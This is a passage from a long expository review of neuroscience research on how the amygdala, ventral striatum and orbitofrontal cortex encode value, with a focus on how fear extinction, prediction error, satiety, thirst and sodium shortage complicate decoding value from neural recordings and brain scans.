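### What extinction leaves behind

Extinction is a clear case of a stored value that behaviour doesn't reveal. A mouse that has learned that a tone signals a shock gradually stops freezing at the tone if it hears it many times without the shock. The mouse may have lost the old association, or it may have learned something new that suppresses the old response.

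Herry, Ciocchi and colleagues (2008), in *Switching on and off fear by distinct neuronal circuits*, recorded 259 neurons in the basal amygdala of 30 mice during this kind of training. The mice heard two tones, only one of which came with a shock. Forty-three neurons (17%) began to respond to the shock tone after the mice had learned to fear it, and another 35 (14%) began to respond to it only after extinction. The researchers called the first group fear neurons and the second extinction neurons. The table shows how both groups responded to the shock tone.

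| Stage | Freezing | Fear neurons | Extinction neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day after the shocks | High | Strong response | Slight decrease |
| After extinction | Low | Decrease | Strong response |
| A week later, in the extinction box | Low | No response | Strong response |
| Back in the box where the shocks occurred | High | Strong response | No response |

The mice received no new shocks before the last stage. Returning them to the original box brought back the fear and the activity of the fear neurons, so the old association must have survived extinction somewhere in the brain.

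During extinction, the mice stopped responding more to the shock tone than to the harmless tone, but the extinction neurons fired only for the shock tone. Someone watching the mice would have concluded that the two tones meant the same to them. A decoder that used only fear neurons would also have missed the difference, because these neurons no longer fired more for the shock tone. Including the extinction neurons would show that one tone had been paired with shock. But the firing of the fear neurons in that box would not show how much fear the tone could still produce elsewhere. To measure that, an experimenter would have to present the tone where the mice first learned about it.

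Extinction neurons became active one trial before the activity of fear neurons began to decline, and freezing fell after that. When the researchers silenced the basal amygdala during extinction training, the mice kept freezing. When they silenced it before returning mice to the original box, the fear did not come back. But silencing had no effect when the mice only had to stay afraid or unafraid. Herry and colleagues concluded that the basal amygdala switches an animal between the two states and probably does not store either memory.

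Kim, Tonegawa and Zhang, at MIT, reached a different conclusion about storage. In *Amygdala Reward Neurons Form and Store Fear Extinction Memory*, they found that BLA neurons that respond to rewards both form and store the extinction memory. Their mice learned to fear a place instead of a tone, which may account for some of the disagreement.

The Picower Institute, where the group works, describes the process as a competition between fear neurons and reward neurons. The fear neurons lie mainly towards the front of the BLA and the reward neurons mainly towards the back. In a follow-up, Zhang, Flick and colleagues (2025) looked for the signal that starts the new learning (*Dopamine induces fear extinction by activating the reward-responding amygdala neurons*). Mice received three shocks in a chamber and the next day spent 45 minutes there without any. In the first 15 minutes, when the absence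 of shocks was still unexpected, dopamine activity at the reward neurons rose each time a mouse stopped freezing. This rise was larger in mice that went on to lose more of their fear (a correlation of 0.88 across eight mice). Dopamine at the fear neurons did not measurably predict extinction.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the dopamine input directly. Silencing the fibres in the back of the BLA impaired extinction, and activating them sped it up. Activating the fibres in the front made fear return late in the session. These results are much stronger evidence than the correlation, which comes from very few animals. They suggest that the brain treats the absence of an expected shock somewhat like a reward.

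This makes value harder to decode. If the reward neurons become active in the chamber, the output of a decoder trained on food rewards might suggest that the mouse likes the place. But the activity could also mean that the mouse has learned not to expect a shock there, while the memory of the shocks remains. To tell the difference, researchers need to know the animal's history or test whether the fear can return.

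The code also includes neurons outside the fear and extinction groups. Lee, An and Choi (2021), in *Longitudinal recordings of single units in the basal amygdala during fear conditioning*, followed neurons for three days and found both groups, as well as neurons that the tone inhibited after fear learning. Individual neurons can also change roles. In Sangha's experiment, 41% of the neurons that had responded to the safety cue but not the fear cue responded to the fear cue after extinction, so a decoder fitted before extinction would need refitting.

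The balance between old and new memories may also depend on how long extinction lasts. Most of these experiments used one or two days of extinction. *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms* (2017) reports that, in rats, neurons in the infralimbic cortex were no longer involved in extinction after repeated sessions. This frontal area has two-way connections with the basal amygdala and normally helps to suppress fear. Findings from brief extinction may therefore not apply to an animal that has heard a harmless tone hundreds of times.

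### Why brain scans often miss these signals

Neurons with opposite preferences often lie side by side. Paton and colleagues found no clear clustering of positive and negative neurons, and Herry and colleagues found fear and extinction neurons intermingled. fMRI may therefore miss information that electrodes pick up, as with face identity in monkeys.

We can estimate how much this could matter from the cell counts in the monkey experiment. Suppose a voxel had the same mixture of neurons as the 196 in that study, and its signal followed their average firing. Suppose also that each of the 61 positive neurons fired 4 more spikes per second for a good picture than for a bad one, and each of the 39 negative neurons fired 4 fewer. The total difference would be (61 − 39) × 4 = 88 spikes per second, or about 0.45 per neuron averaged over all 196. That is about a ninth of the change in any one value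 neuron.

Multivoxel pattern analysis can help only if the mixture varies from one voxel to the next. Intermingling could explain why Witkowski and colleagues failed to decode the expected odour from the human amygdala.

Scans can still detect signals that many neighbouring neurons share. In *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning*, Prévost, McNamee and colleagues (2013) scanned people at more than four times the resolution of a standard scan, which has 3 mm voxels. The participants saw pairs of cues. In one session, one cue in each pair led to a pleasant liquid on 60% of trials, and the other to a neutral liquid equally often. After a number of trials, the two cues swapped liquids. Another session replaced the pleasant liquid with an unpleasant one.

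The researchers compared two ways of learning the cues' values. A model-free learner adjusts its estimate of a cue's value slightly after each outcome that follows the cue. A model-based learner also uses knowledge of how the task works. If the neutral liquid arrives after the cue that used to bring the pleasant one, a model-based learner can infer that the cues have swapped and raise its estimate for the other cue before that cue appears again. A simple model-free learner can't raise that estimate until the other cue has appeared and been followed by the pleasant liquid.

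The model-based account fitted amygdala activity better than three model-free accounts. The probability that it was the most common of the four across people was 0.93 for the pleasant session and 0.94 for the unpleasant one. However, the estimated chance that it was the best account for any one person was only 0.55 and 0.64, compared with 0.25 if all four had been equally common. A simpler version of the model, which lacked information about when swaps were likely, gave almost identical estimates of value, so the researchers had to distinguish the two by the confidence each assigned to its predictions. The full model clearly fitted better in the unpleasant session (a probability of 0.99), but the evidence from the pleasant session was weak (0.68).

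In human scans, amygdala activity can also reflect longer-term plans. Zangemeister, Grabenhorst and Schultz (2016), in *Neural Basis for Economic Saving Strategies in Human Amygdala-Prefrontal Reward Circuits*, found that it predicted people's saving plans, and the value of those plans, up to two minutes before they reached their goal.

Valence may be easier to detect in some parts of the amygdala than in others. If human fear and reward neurons are separated from front to back, as they are in mice, a scan could distinguish the two areas even though it can't tell neighbouring cells apart.

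## Expected reward and prediction error in the ventral striatum

Activity in the ventral striatum is easy to detect with a scanner but hard to interpret, because expected value, prediction error, motivation to act and movement tend to be correlated. A decoder trained on one of them can therefore estimate the others fairly well.

### Separating value from prediction error

If a cue is followed by one drop of juice half of the time, the expected reward is 0.5 drops. The prediction error (reward received minus reward expected) is then 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 drops when the juice comes and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 drops when it doesn't.

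Cues produce prediction errors too. Before a cue appears, an animal expects the average reward per trial. If that is 0.5 drops, a cue that guarantees one drop produces an error of +0.5, and a cue that guarantees nothing produces an error of −0.5. The error at the cue is then the cue's value minus a constant, so value and error are perfectly correlated, and an experiment that only varies cue value can't separate them. Comparing an expected drop with an unexpected one is more informative, because the reward is the same and only the error differs.

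Another solution is to add gains and losses unrelated to the item on offer. Researchers at Caltech did this in a scanning experiment published in 2008. Sixteen people who had not eaten for four hours first bid for 50 snacks, under auction rules that made it best to bid what each snack was worth to them. In the scanner, they saw each snack with two sums of money between −$3 and +$3. One was a price or payment that applied only if they took the snack, and the other was a random gain or loss that applied either way.

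The bid measured the snack's "goal value". Subtracting a price or adding a payment gave the "decision value", the net value of taking the snack. The prediction error was the total for the trial minus a running average of earlier trials. In the examples below, the person takes the snack each time and the running average is $1.

| Goal value | Price or payment | Decision value | Random gain or loss | Total | Prediction error |
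|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −$1 | $1 | +$2 | $3 | +$2 |
| $2 | −$1 | $1 | −$2 | −$1 | −$2 |
| $0.50 | +$2 | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 | +$1.50 |

With snacks alone, the correlation between goal value and prediction error would have been 0.78. The added sums reduced it to 0.31. Decision value and prediction error were harder to separate and still had a correlation of 0.57.

Activity in the medial OFC tracked goal value, activity in the central OFC tracked decision value, and activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction error. Striatal activity showed no relation to goal value or decision value even at a lenient statistical threshold, which is good evidence that it did not simply reflect how much people wanted the snack. The case for a full prediction error is weaker, because striatal activity rose with the price or payment and the random gain but not with the bid. When people took a snack,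 its worth was part of what they received, so a full prediction error should have risen with the bid too. Striatal activity may have reflected the money more than the overall reward.

A prediction error could also explain why Bartra, McGuire and Kable found that ventral striatal activity increased with subjective value both at the decision and at the outcome.

### Predicting purchases

Accumbens activity can help predict a decision even if it is not a pure value signal. Knutson, Rick and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Predictors of Purchases*, scanned 26 people as they shopped. Participants saw 80 products over two sessions, with $20 to spend in each session. Each product appeared alone for four seconds and then with its price for another four, after which the participant chose whether to buy it. One randomly selected choice per session was carried out.

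Accumbens activity rose with how much people wanted the product, beginning before they saw the price. Medial prefrontal activity was higher when the price was low relative to what they were willing to pay, and right insula activity was lower before purchases. A model using all three regions together predicted choices with 60% accuracy in cross-validation, where chance was 50%. This is less useful than it may sound, because participants bought only about 30% of the products, so always guessing "no" would have been right about 70% of the time over all the trials.

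Knutson and colleagues found that participants' own ratings of the products and prices fitted their choices much better than brain activity did. On a scale where 0 means no better than a model without predictors, the ratings scored 0.528, brain activity scored 0.105, and the two together scored 0.533. Brain activity therefore added a little information that the ratings lacked. However, participants gave the ratings after the scan, so their earlier choices may have influenced the ratings and exaggerated the advantage over brain activity.

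Preparation for a particular movement can't explain the early accumbens signal, because participants pressed a button whether they bought or refused, and they didn't learn which button meant "yes" until the choice screen appeared. Prediction error is a more serious alternative. The Caltech researchers pointed out that when a product appears, the error is its value minus the average value of the products before it, so the error and the value are very highly correlated. *Neural mechanisms of credit card spending* describes striatal activity in this task as predicting purchases early on, but no longer significantly by the decision. This would fit a brief prediction error better than a value signal that lasts until the choice, although Knutson and colleagues still found a small difference in the accumbens at that point.

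### What striatal imaging measures

The fMRI signal in a region mainly reflects the input its cells receive and the processing within it, and is a poorer guide to the spikes the region sends out. The ventral striatum receives dense input from midbrain dopamine neurons, which signal prediction errors, so a prediction error signal in a striatal scan may come largely from the midbrain. Striatal neurons could at the same time be firing in proportion to expected reward, which an electrode would detect. Scans and electrode recordings could therefore produce different results in the same task, and both could be correct.

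Decoding value from a striatal scan is good evidence that value-related information reaches the region, but it doesn't show that the ventral striatum stores the value or passes it on. In the odour experiment by Witkowski and colleagues, accumbens activity accompanied a stronger influence of expectations on choice. Dopamine input could also have contributed to that activity.

### Value, direction and motivation in rats

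Recordings from single neurons avoid this problem, but researchers still have to separate value from action. Roesch, Singh and colleagues recorded from the ventral striatum while rats chose between two wells of sugar water (*Ventral Striatal Neurons Encode the Value of the Chosen Action in Rats*, 2009). *Impact of size and delay on neural activity* (Roesch and Bryden, 2011) describes the task and results. The rat had to go left after one odour and right after another, and could choose either well after a third. In some blocks of trials, one well delivered its reward after half a second and the other after one to seven seconds. In other blocks, the delays were equal and one well gave a larger reward.

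Most neurons that responded to the odours fired more when the rat expected the better reward in one particular direction. A neuron that preferred the left might fire strongly before a move to a large reward there, but not before a move to the same reward on the right. These neurons differ from the monkey OFC cells that follow the value of the chosen juice wherever it appears. A decoder has to account for the direction of movement to read value from the rat neurons.

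The neurons' firing also varied with how fast the rats responded, so Roesch and Bryden suggested that it reflected motivation. Before the movement, firing was higher for the short delay, which the rats preferred, but during the wait at the well it was higher for the long delay. A decoder trained on activity from before the movement could therefore rank the two rewards in the wrong order during the wait.

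The neurons also did not put size and delay on a common scale. Rats preferred the earlier reward about as strongly as the larger one, but neurons that responded to size showed only a slight, statistically insignificant tendency to respond to delay as well, so a decoder trained on size might not work for delay. By contrast, midbrain dopamine neurons that fired more for cues predicting an early reward also tended to fire more for cues predicting a large one.

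Roesch's laboratory later used a threat to separate value from motivation. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes the task: one odour signalled a large reward, another a small reward, and a third a small reward with the risk of bitter quinine if the rat went to the wrong well. The threat gives the rat more reason to respond correctly without making the reward better. A neuron that follows motivation should therefore respond strongly to both the threat and the large reward, while one that follows value should do so only to the large reward. Bissonette, Burton and colleagues (2013), in *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation*, found both kinds of neuron.

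Some ventral striatal neurons may reflect how good the whole situation is. *Signatures of Value Comparison in Ventral Striatum Neurons* cites a monkey experiment in which 20% of ventral striatal cells followed the sum of two options' values and only 5% followed the difference, about as many as expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. The sum can't guide a choice, because options worth 4 and 1 have the same total as options worth 3 and 2. However, the paper's own recordings suggest that ventral striatal neurons do help compare options, so their role in choice remains unsettled.

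Neurons outside the ventral striatum also encode reward value. Ottenheimer, Richard and Janak (2018), in *Ventral pallidum encodes relative reward value*, recorded from rats that received two tasty rewards, one of which they preferred. The ventral pallidum, a major target of the accumbens, encoded the rewards' relative value earlier and more robustly than the accumbens did, so the pallidum probably gets at least some of this information from elsewhere.

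### From value to choice in monkeys

Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, recorded ventral striatal neurons while monkeys made decisions. Six pictures stood for amounts of liquid from 0.12 to 0.42 ml. A monkey held down a button and saw one picture. It could release the button to take that reward, or keep holding and accept the reward shown by a second picture. The monkeys usually took the pictures for larger rewards and refused those for smaller ones, so value and choice were closely related. But they sometimes took the 0.30 ml picture and sometimes refused it, so the researchers could compare firing between the two choices while value stayed the same.

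They recorded 125 neurons in two monkeys and tested, moment by moment, whether value or choice better explained each neuron's firing. At some point in the decision, value was the better explanation for 42 neurons, choice was the better explanation for 56, and 81 showed an intermediate signal. These counts overlap because some neurons changed from one signal to another. On average, the value signal came first, then the intermediate signal, then the choice signal. Neurons that changed to a choice signal typically did so about half a second after the picture appeared.

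The choice signal mostly did not reflect movement. When the monkeys only had to release the button, without making a decision, just 7 of the 56 choice neurons responded around the time of the release. The neurons' firing followed the value of the second picture if the monkey had refused the first, but they barely responded to the second if the monkey had already taken the first. They seem to have followed the reward the monkey could still get, rather than what a picture was worth in general.

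The task doesn't separate value from prediction error, though. The monkey couldn't know which picture would appear first, so a high-value picture was also better than expected, and the early value signal could be a prediction error signal.

Nejime and colleagues also stimulated the ventral striatum electrically while the monkeys decided. This changed how often the monkeys took the 0.30 ml picture, but had little effect on how quickly they released the button. Activating the dopamine fibres that reach the region changed choices too. These results support a role for the ventral striatum in the decision itself. But electrical stimulation at some sites made the monkeys more likely to take the picture, and at others less likely, which would be surprising if it simply increased the picture's value.

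### When the reward will come

In many models of learning, including PVLV, the ventral striatum predicts reward and dopamine neurons compare this prediction with the reward that arrives. Takahashi, Langdon and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Specificity of Reward Prediction Errors Signaled by Putative Dopamine Neurons*, tested this idea by damaging the ventral striatum. They used the same kind of two-well task as Roesch and colleagues, and changed either the timing of the reward or the number of drops.

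Seven rats had damage to the ventral striatum on one side of the brain, and nine control rats had sham surgery. The damage covered an average of 57% of its target, the accumbens core. Leaving the other side intact kept the rats' behaviour normal, so differences in behaviour could not explain differences in firing. The researchers recorded from the midbrain on the damaged side and identified likely dopamine neurons by the shape of their spikes. About 30 neurons in each group responded to reward. The table shows how these neurons responded when the reward first changed.

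| Change | Control rats | Rats with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Extra drop arrives | Firing rises | Firing rises |
| Expected extra drop is missing | Firing falls | Unclear |
| Reward arrives earlier than expected | Firing rises | No clear change |
| Reward fails to arrive on time | Firing falls | No clear change |

If the ventral striatum supplied the whole prediction, rats with damage there should have found every reward unexpected, and the neurons' firing should have stayed high. Rewards should also have been unexpected whenever they came if the damage had removed only the prediction of their timing. Instead, the neurons responded as if each reward had come at the expected time.

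Takahashi and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model that learns the amount of reward and the length of the wait separately. The model calculates an error when it moves from one stage of the trial to the next. Either the arrival of a reward or the end of the expected wait can trigger this move. If the model expects one drop after half a second but the drop comes after three, the intact model has an error of 0 − 1 = −1 at half a second, then a positive error when the drop arrives. A model that has lost the expected duration is still in the waiting stage at three seconds, so its error is 1 − 1 = 0. If two drops arrive instead of one, the error is 2 − 1 = +1 in both models.

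The damaged model also fails to detect a missing extra drop. The recordings can't show whether this is correct, because dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that a further fall is hard to measure. More complete damage, or damage on both sides, might also have disrupted predictions about amount. But rats with more damage did not lose more of the timing signal, and even modest damage abolished it. The rats had trained extensively, so the ventral striatum could still have a broader role early in learning.

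According to *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum*, scans of people predicting when a reward would come showed that midbrain activity followed a reward prediction error, while ventral striatal activity followed the accuracy of their timing. This counts against treating every striatal response as a reward prediction error.

*Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in the rat ventral striatum reflected past rewards over longer periods than dopamine signals in the dorsal striatum did. Calculating expected reward from only the last few trials may therefore give the wrong prediction error.

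The ventral striatum thus seems to give dopamine neurons information about when a reward is expected more than about how large it will be. Its neurons carry information about amount, as the rat and monkey recordings show, but dopamine neurons can apparently get the expected amount from another source. Even an accurate estimate of expected reward decoded from the ventral striatum may therefore differ from the prediction that dopamine neurons use.

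## How hunger, thirst and satiety change the reading

Most of the animals and people in the experiments so far were hungry or thirsty, and the researchers tried to keep them that way. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues even discarded the trials on which a monkey's exchange rate between two juices had shifted as it drank. Other researchers produce such shifts on purpose by changing hunger, thirst or another drive.

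### The devaluation test

*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* (Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2016) describes the standard devaluation experiment. A rat learns in separate sessions to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. The experimenter then devalues one food, say the pellets, by letting the rat eat as many as it wants. The rat then gets both levers together for the first time, and neither produces anything. Healthy rats press the sugar-water lever more.

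The levers must deliver no food during the test. Otherwise, a rat sated on pellets could learn by trial and error that they were no longer worth pressing for. Suppose training gave each lever a value of 5. A rat that stored only these values would press both levers equally, because nothing has happened at either lever to change them. A rat that remembers which food each lever produces can instead use the food's current value, perhaps 1 for pellets and 5 for sugar water, and press more for sugar water. Devaluation therefore distinguishes a value stored with the lever from one the rat works out when it faces the lever.

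Damage to the BLA, the taste region of the insular cortex, the core of the nucleus accumbens or part of the dorsal striatum abolishes the rats' preference. Inactivating the BLA while a rat eats its fill also abolishes the preference, but inactivating it afterwards does not. Mannella and colleagues conclude that the BLA updates the food's value during the meal and that the insular cortex stores it for later. Rats with OFC damage still pass the lever test, but when a food loses its value, they fail to reduce their response to a cue that already predicted it.

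The test doesn't rule out the possibility that the rat stored a new, lower value for the pellets while it was eating them and becoming full, then recalled that value at the levers. To exclude this, an experimenter has to test an animal in a bodily state in which it has never experienced the outcome.

### Fed on one food and not others

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist then at Oxford, discovered by accident that a food an animal has just eaten loses more of its appeal than other foods do, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* recounts that Rolls was recording from a neuron in a monkey's hypothalamus that had stopped responding once the monkey had eaten its fill of something sweet. When Rolls offered the monkey a peanut from his pocket, the neuron responded very strongly.

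Critchley and Rolls (1996), in *Hunger and Satiety Modify the Responses of Olfactory and Visual Neurons*, looked for the same effect in the OFC of three macaques. They measured a neuron's response to several foods, fed the monkey one of them until it refused more, and measured again. One neuron fired 26.7 spikes per second for the smell of blackcurrant juice and 29 for banana. After the monkey had drunk its fill of blackcurrant juice, the neuron fired at its resting rate of 17 spikes per second for blackcurrant and at 36 for banana.

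Of nine neurons that responded to food odours, seven showed a statistically significant drop in response that was specific to the food the monkey had eaten. So did eight of nine neurons that responded to the sight of food. Averaged over eight neurons of each kind, the response to the eaten food fell to 30% of its original size, while responses to other foods hardly changed. The samples are small, but the effect is large. Because the drop is specific to one food, a decoder can't correct for hunger by multiplying every estimate by the same number. It has to lower its estimate for the eaten food and keep the others up.

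Satiety can affect even a single neuron's responses to sight and taste differently. After a monkey drank 200 ml of a solution of monosodium glutamate, a savoury flavouring, one cell's response to the sight of the syringe fell from 56.5 to 40.1 spikes per second, but its response to the taste did not change. A decoder that used this cell would produce a different reading depending on whether the monkey was looking at the solution or tasting it.

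In *Reward-specific satiety and reward-specific motivation*, Rolls, Zhang and Feng (2025) argue that satiety changes the connections between the OFC and the taste and visual neurons that supply it. Those input neurons respond to a food regardless of its value, so their firing stays the same. Fatigue in the OFC neurons can't explain the change either, because they still respond to other foods. Rolls and colleagues propose that each connection weakens with use during a meal, perhaps because it slowly runs out of the chemical that carries the signal.

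Suppose the taste neurons for chicken and those for banana each fire 20 spikes per second, and each spike contributes 0.5 units of input to an OFC neuron. Both foods then provide 10 units per second. If a meal of chicken weakens the chicken connections to 0.1 units per spike, chicken provides only 2 units per second while banana still provides 10. Rolls and colleagues simulated a network of this kind, which requires connections that weaken much more slowly than those in models of short-term memory.

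People who smell a food for about as long as a meal lasts come to find the smell somewhat less pleasant, even though nothing has reached their stomachs, which fits the theory. But the evidence for the weakening itself is indirect, and the argument by elimination does not account for the possibility that some other input selectively inhibits the response to one food. Rolls and colleagues also accept that an animal needs signals from the gut to stop eating altogether.

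### From the food to its cue

A cue that was not part of the meal can also lose value. Gottfried, O'Doherty and Dolan (2003), in *Encoding Predictive Reward Value in Human Amygdala and Orbitofrontal Cortex*, taught people that arbitrary pictures predicted food odours, and scanned their brains before and after devaluing one odour. Amygdala and OFC responses to the picture for that odour decreased, while responses to the other picture were maintained. Eating should not weaken the connections that carry information about an arbitrary picture, so if the theory of Rolls and colleagues is right, the picture must act by evoking a representation of the food, whose own connections have weakened.

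Howard and Kahnt combined devaluation with pattern analysis in *Identity-Specific Reward Representations in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Modulated by Selective Devaluation* (2017). Hungry participants chose to smell the strong versions of two food odours that they valued equally, and the experimenters then used a meal to devalue one of the two. This changed the OFC patterns that represented the specific reward. The result fits the idea that separate cells encode the value of each reward better than the idea that the OFC holds only a map of which reward follows which cue, since a meal should not change such a map. However, a map that included value as a feature of each state would also change. Under either account, a decoder of outcome identity that works before a meal may need refitting afterwards.

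People can also keep choosing a reward after it has lost its value. In *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior*, Liu, Porter and colleagues taught 48 people which symbols predicted a sweet food odour and which a savoury one. The next day, participants ate a meal that matched one of the odours, then chose between the symbols without receiving any odours. In 25 participants, the researchers aimed magnetic pulses at the posterior lateral OFC network before the meal. These participants chose the symbols for the odour that matched the meal more often than they did after sham stimulation (p = 0.0003). In the other 23, pulses aimed at the anterior OFC network before the meal had no such effect, but pulses before learning on the first day did impair choices after the meal.

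With or without the pulses, participants rated the odour that matched the meal as less pleasant. After the pulses, they valued the outcome less but did not fully apply this new value to the cue. A researcher relying on their pleasantness ratings would therefore have misjudged their choices. The pulses came before the meal and probably reduced activity for most of an hour, so the experiment can't show whether they interfered during the meal or during the choice.

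### Hunger and cues in the amygdala

Mice show a similar loss of response to food cues in the basal amygdala. *State-specific gating of salient cues by midbrain dopaminergic input to basal amygdala* (2019) reports imaging of neurons there and the midbrain dopamine fibres that reach them. The neurons did not respond to arbitrary pictures at first, but came to respond to pictures that predicted food or punishment. The dopamine fibres also came to respond to both kinds of cue.

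Once the mice had eaten their fill, both neurons and fibres responded much less to food cues. Responses to cues for unavoidable punishment persisted or grew, so the mice had not just become sleepy or inattentive. Separate but intermingled neurons responded to the two kinds of cue. A decoder that subtracted punishment-cell activity from food-cell activity would therefore give a lower value estimate after a meal, even if the mouse had learned nothing new about either cue. The study proposes that the dopamine input gates the neurons, strengthening their responses to whatever currently matters. Recordings alone can't confirm this, since a hunger signal from elsewhere could change the fibres and the neurons separately.

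The evidence from monkeys is less consistent. *Recent Advances in Neural Circuits for Taste Perception in Hunger* cites recordings of amygdala neurons that responded to sugar solution in hungry monkeys but not in sated ones. But according to *Hippocampal Discoveries*, Rolls's laboratory found that the effects of satiety were less clear in the amygdala than in the hypothalamus.

Dopamine neurons' responses to cues depend on which need an animal has, as well as on whether it is hungry or full. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) presented cues for food and water in the same session. Overlapping groups of dopamine neurons responded to both, but the size of the response depended on hunger for food cues and on thirst for water cues. The researchers then created artificial hunger by stimulating AgRP neurons,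 cells in the hypothalamus that promote eating. This made responses to food cues larger than in natural hunger but did not increase responses to water cues.

Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found part of the mechanism by which hunger changes dopamine responses. AgRP neurons act indirectly, by reducing the inhibition that dopamine neurons receive, so dopamine neurons can respond more strongly when the animal meets food. AgRP neurons also suppress dopamine responses to rewards other than food. A hungry animal's dopamine response to a non-food reward may therefore be small because of hunger, whatever the animal has learned about that reward.

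### Thirst across the whole brain

In *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019) recorded 23,881 neurons across 34 brain regions in 21 mice. One odour signalled that licking a spout would bring water, and another signalled that it would not. The thirsty mice completed about 226 trials on average before they had drunk enough and stopped responding. The researchers then presented the same odours to the sated mice for about 78 more trials.

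In thirsty mice, the water odour set off activity that began in the olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300, well before the first lick. In sated mice, the same odour caused only a weaker, brief response in many regions. Fifty-four percent of the neurons changed their firing during the task.

Thirst was also detectable before any odour appeared. The resting activity of 8,395 neurons (35%), spread through every region, differed depending on whether the mouse was thirsty or sated. In one session, a linear decoder used olfactory neurons' activity in the second before the odour to separate thirsty from sated trials. Given one trial of each kind, it would correctly tell which was which 94% of the time.

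If the training data include both thirsty and sated trials, a decoder can predict fairly well whether the mouse will lick for water by detecting thirst alone. On thirsty trials, it would then assign a high value even to the odour that predicts nothing. Testing the decoder on both odours at the same level of thirst would expose this mistake.

Allen and colleagues also decoded which odour the mouse was smelling. After satiation, accuracy fell significantly in 18 of the 29 regions with enough recordings, and in much of the brain it was close to chance. But they had trained this decoder only on trials when the mouse was thirsty, so some of the drop may have occurred because the pattern for each odour changed, not because the information was lost.

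The mice always became sated late in the session, so tiredness or a slow drift in the recordings could have looked like satiety. To separate thirst from time, the researchers took seven mice that had already drunk enough and used light to stimulate thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, which senses the body's need for water. The mice started licking for water again, and stopped when the stimulation ended. During stimulation, resting activity rose in 67% of the 1,781 neurons where it had fallen with satiety, and fell in 71% of the 1,417 where it had risen. Tiredness or drift would not have produced these reversals.

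Artificial thirst did not return activity in every brain region to its thirsty state. Decoders trained on natural thirst and satiety classified the stimulated mice as thirsty from activity in the OFC, the agranular insular cortex and the secondary motor cortex. Decoders for the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still classified them as sated, perhaps because these regions retained information about how much the mice had recently drunk. The mice behaved as if thirsty, so in this case OFC activity predicted their behavior better than medial prefrontal or retrosplenial activity did.

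### A cue for salt

Experiments with salt can close the gap in the devaluation test. Laboratory rats get plenty of sodium in their food, so they have almost certainly never been short of it. An experimenter can make them sodium-deficient for the first time and test how they respond to a cue they already know.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats to associate levers with tastes. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a pulse of water about three times as salty as the sea flowed into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so the rat could not refuse it. A different lever and sound predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats didn't have to press any of the levers. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the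 salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the bodily signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. Salt this strong had always tasted disgusting to the rats, but the first time the salt lever appeared, they approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day.

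A rat that relied on a stored value would have avoided the lever on that first presentation and changed its behaviour only gradually, after finding several times that the lever now led to something good. General excitement is also a poor explanation, because the rats continued to ignore the lever that predicted nothing. They also didn't approach the sugar lever more than before, though they already liked it so much that an increase would have been hard to see. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a lever as attractive.

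Later that day, the researchers gave the rats the salty water again. The rats licked their paws and stuck out their tongues, as rats do for pleasant tastes, 40 times as much as on any earlier day. Several days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the salty water since the test day.

The change did not extend to every kind of behaviour. Robinson and Berridge point to earlier experiments in which newly sodium-depleted rats did not perform actions that had once earned them salt until they had tasted salt while depleted. Whether a sodium-depleted rat "wants" salt may therefore depend on whether the experimenter measures what it approaches or what it works for.

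In 21 other rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. The combination of salt lever and sodium shortage raised Fos most in part of the nucleus accumbens, to many times its normal level. Sodium shortage alone had smaller effects in fewer places. Fos more than tripled in the OFC, but with so few animals the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Fos builds up too slowly to show what happened when the lever first appeared. Recordings during tasting are more direct. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that salt reduced the activity of rats' midbrain dopamine neurons below its resting level when sodium was normal, but raised it above the peaks recorded for sugar after sodium depletion.

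### Computing value from the current state

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out a term for later rewards, it is

value now = learned value + log κ

where κ (kappa) represents the animal's current state. In the state in which the rat learned about the cue, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value stands. If the learned value is −2 and sodium shortage raises κ to 50, the natural logarithm is about 3.9 and the value becomes +1.9. Multiplying −2 by κ instead would never make it positive.

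A single κ for all cues would also have added 3.9 to the value of the lever that predicted nothing, but the rats ignored that lever. The increase has to apply to the salt cue alone, so the brain must combine the drive with the identity of the expected outcome. The rats had learned that the other lever predicted a salty taste, but the rule that salt is good when sodium is low was presumably inborn, since they had never had a chance to learn it.

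The brain may therefore not store a value for what an animal will want in a new bodily state. Before the injections, a perfect decoder of the salt lever's value would have correctly given a strongly negative estimate, and better recordings would not have revealed that the rat would soon be attracted to the lever. A researcher could have predicted the attraction by decoding which outcome the rat expected, but only if they knew separately how sodium shortage changes the value of salt.

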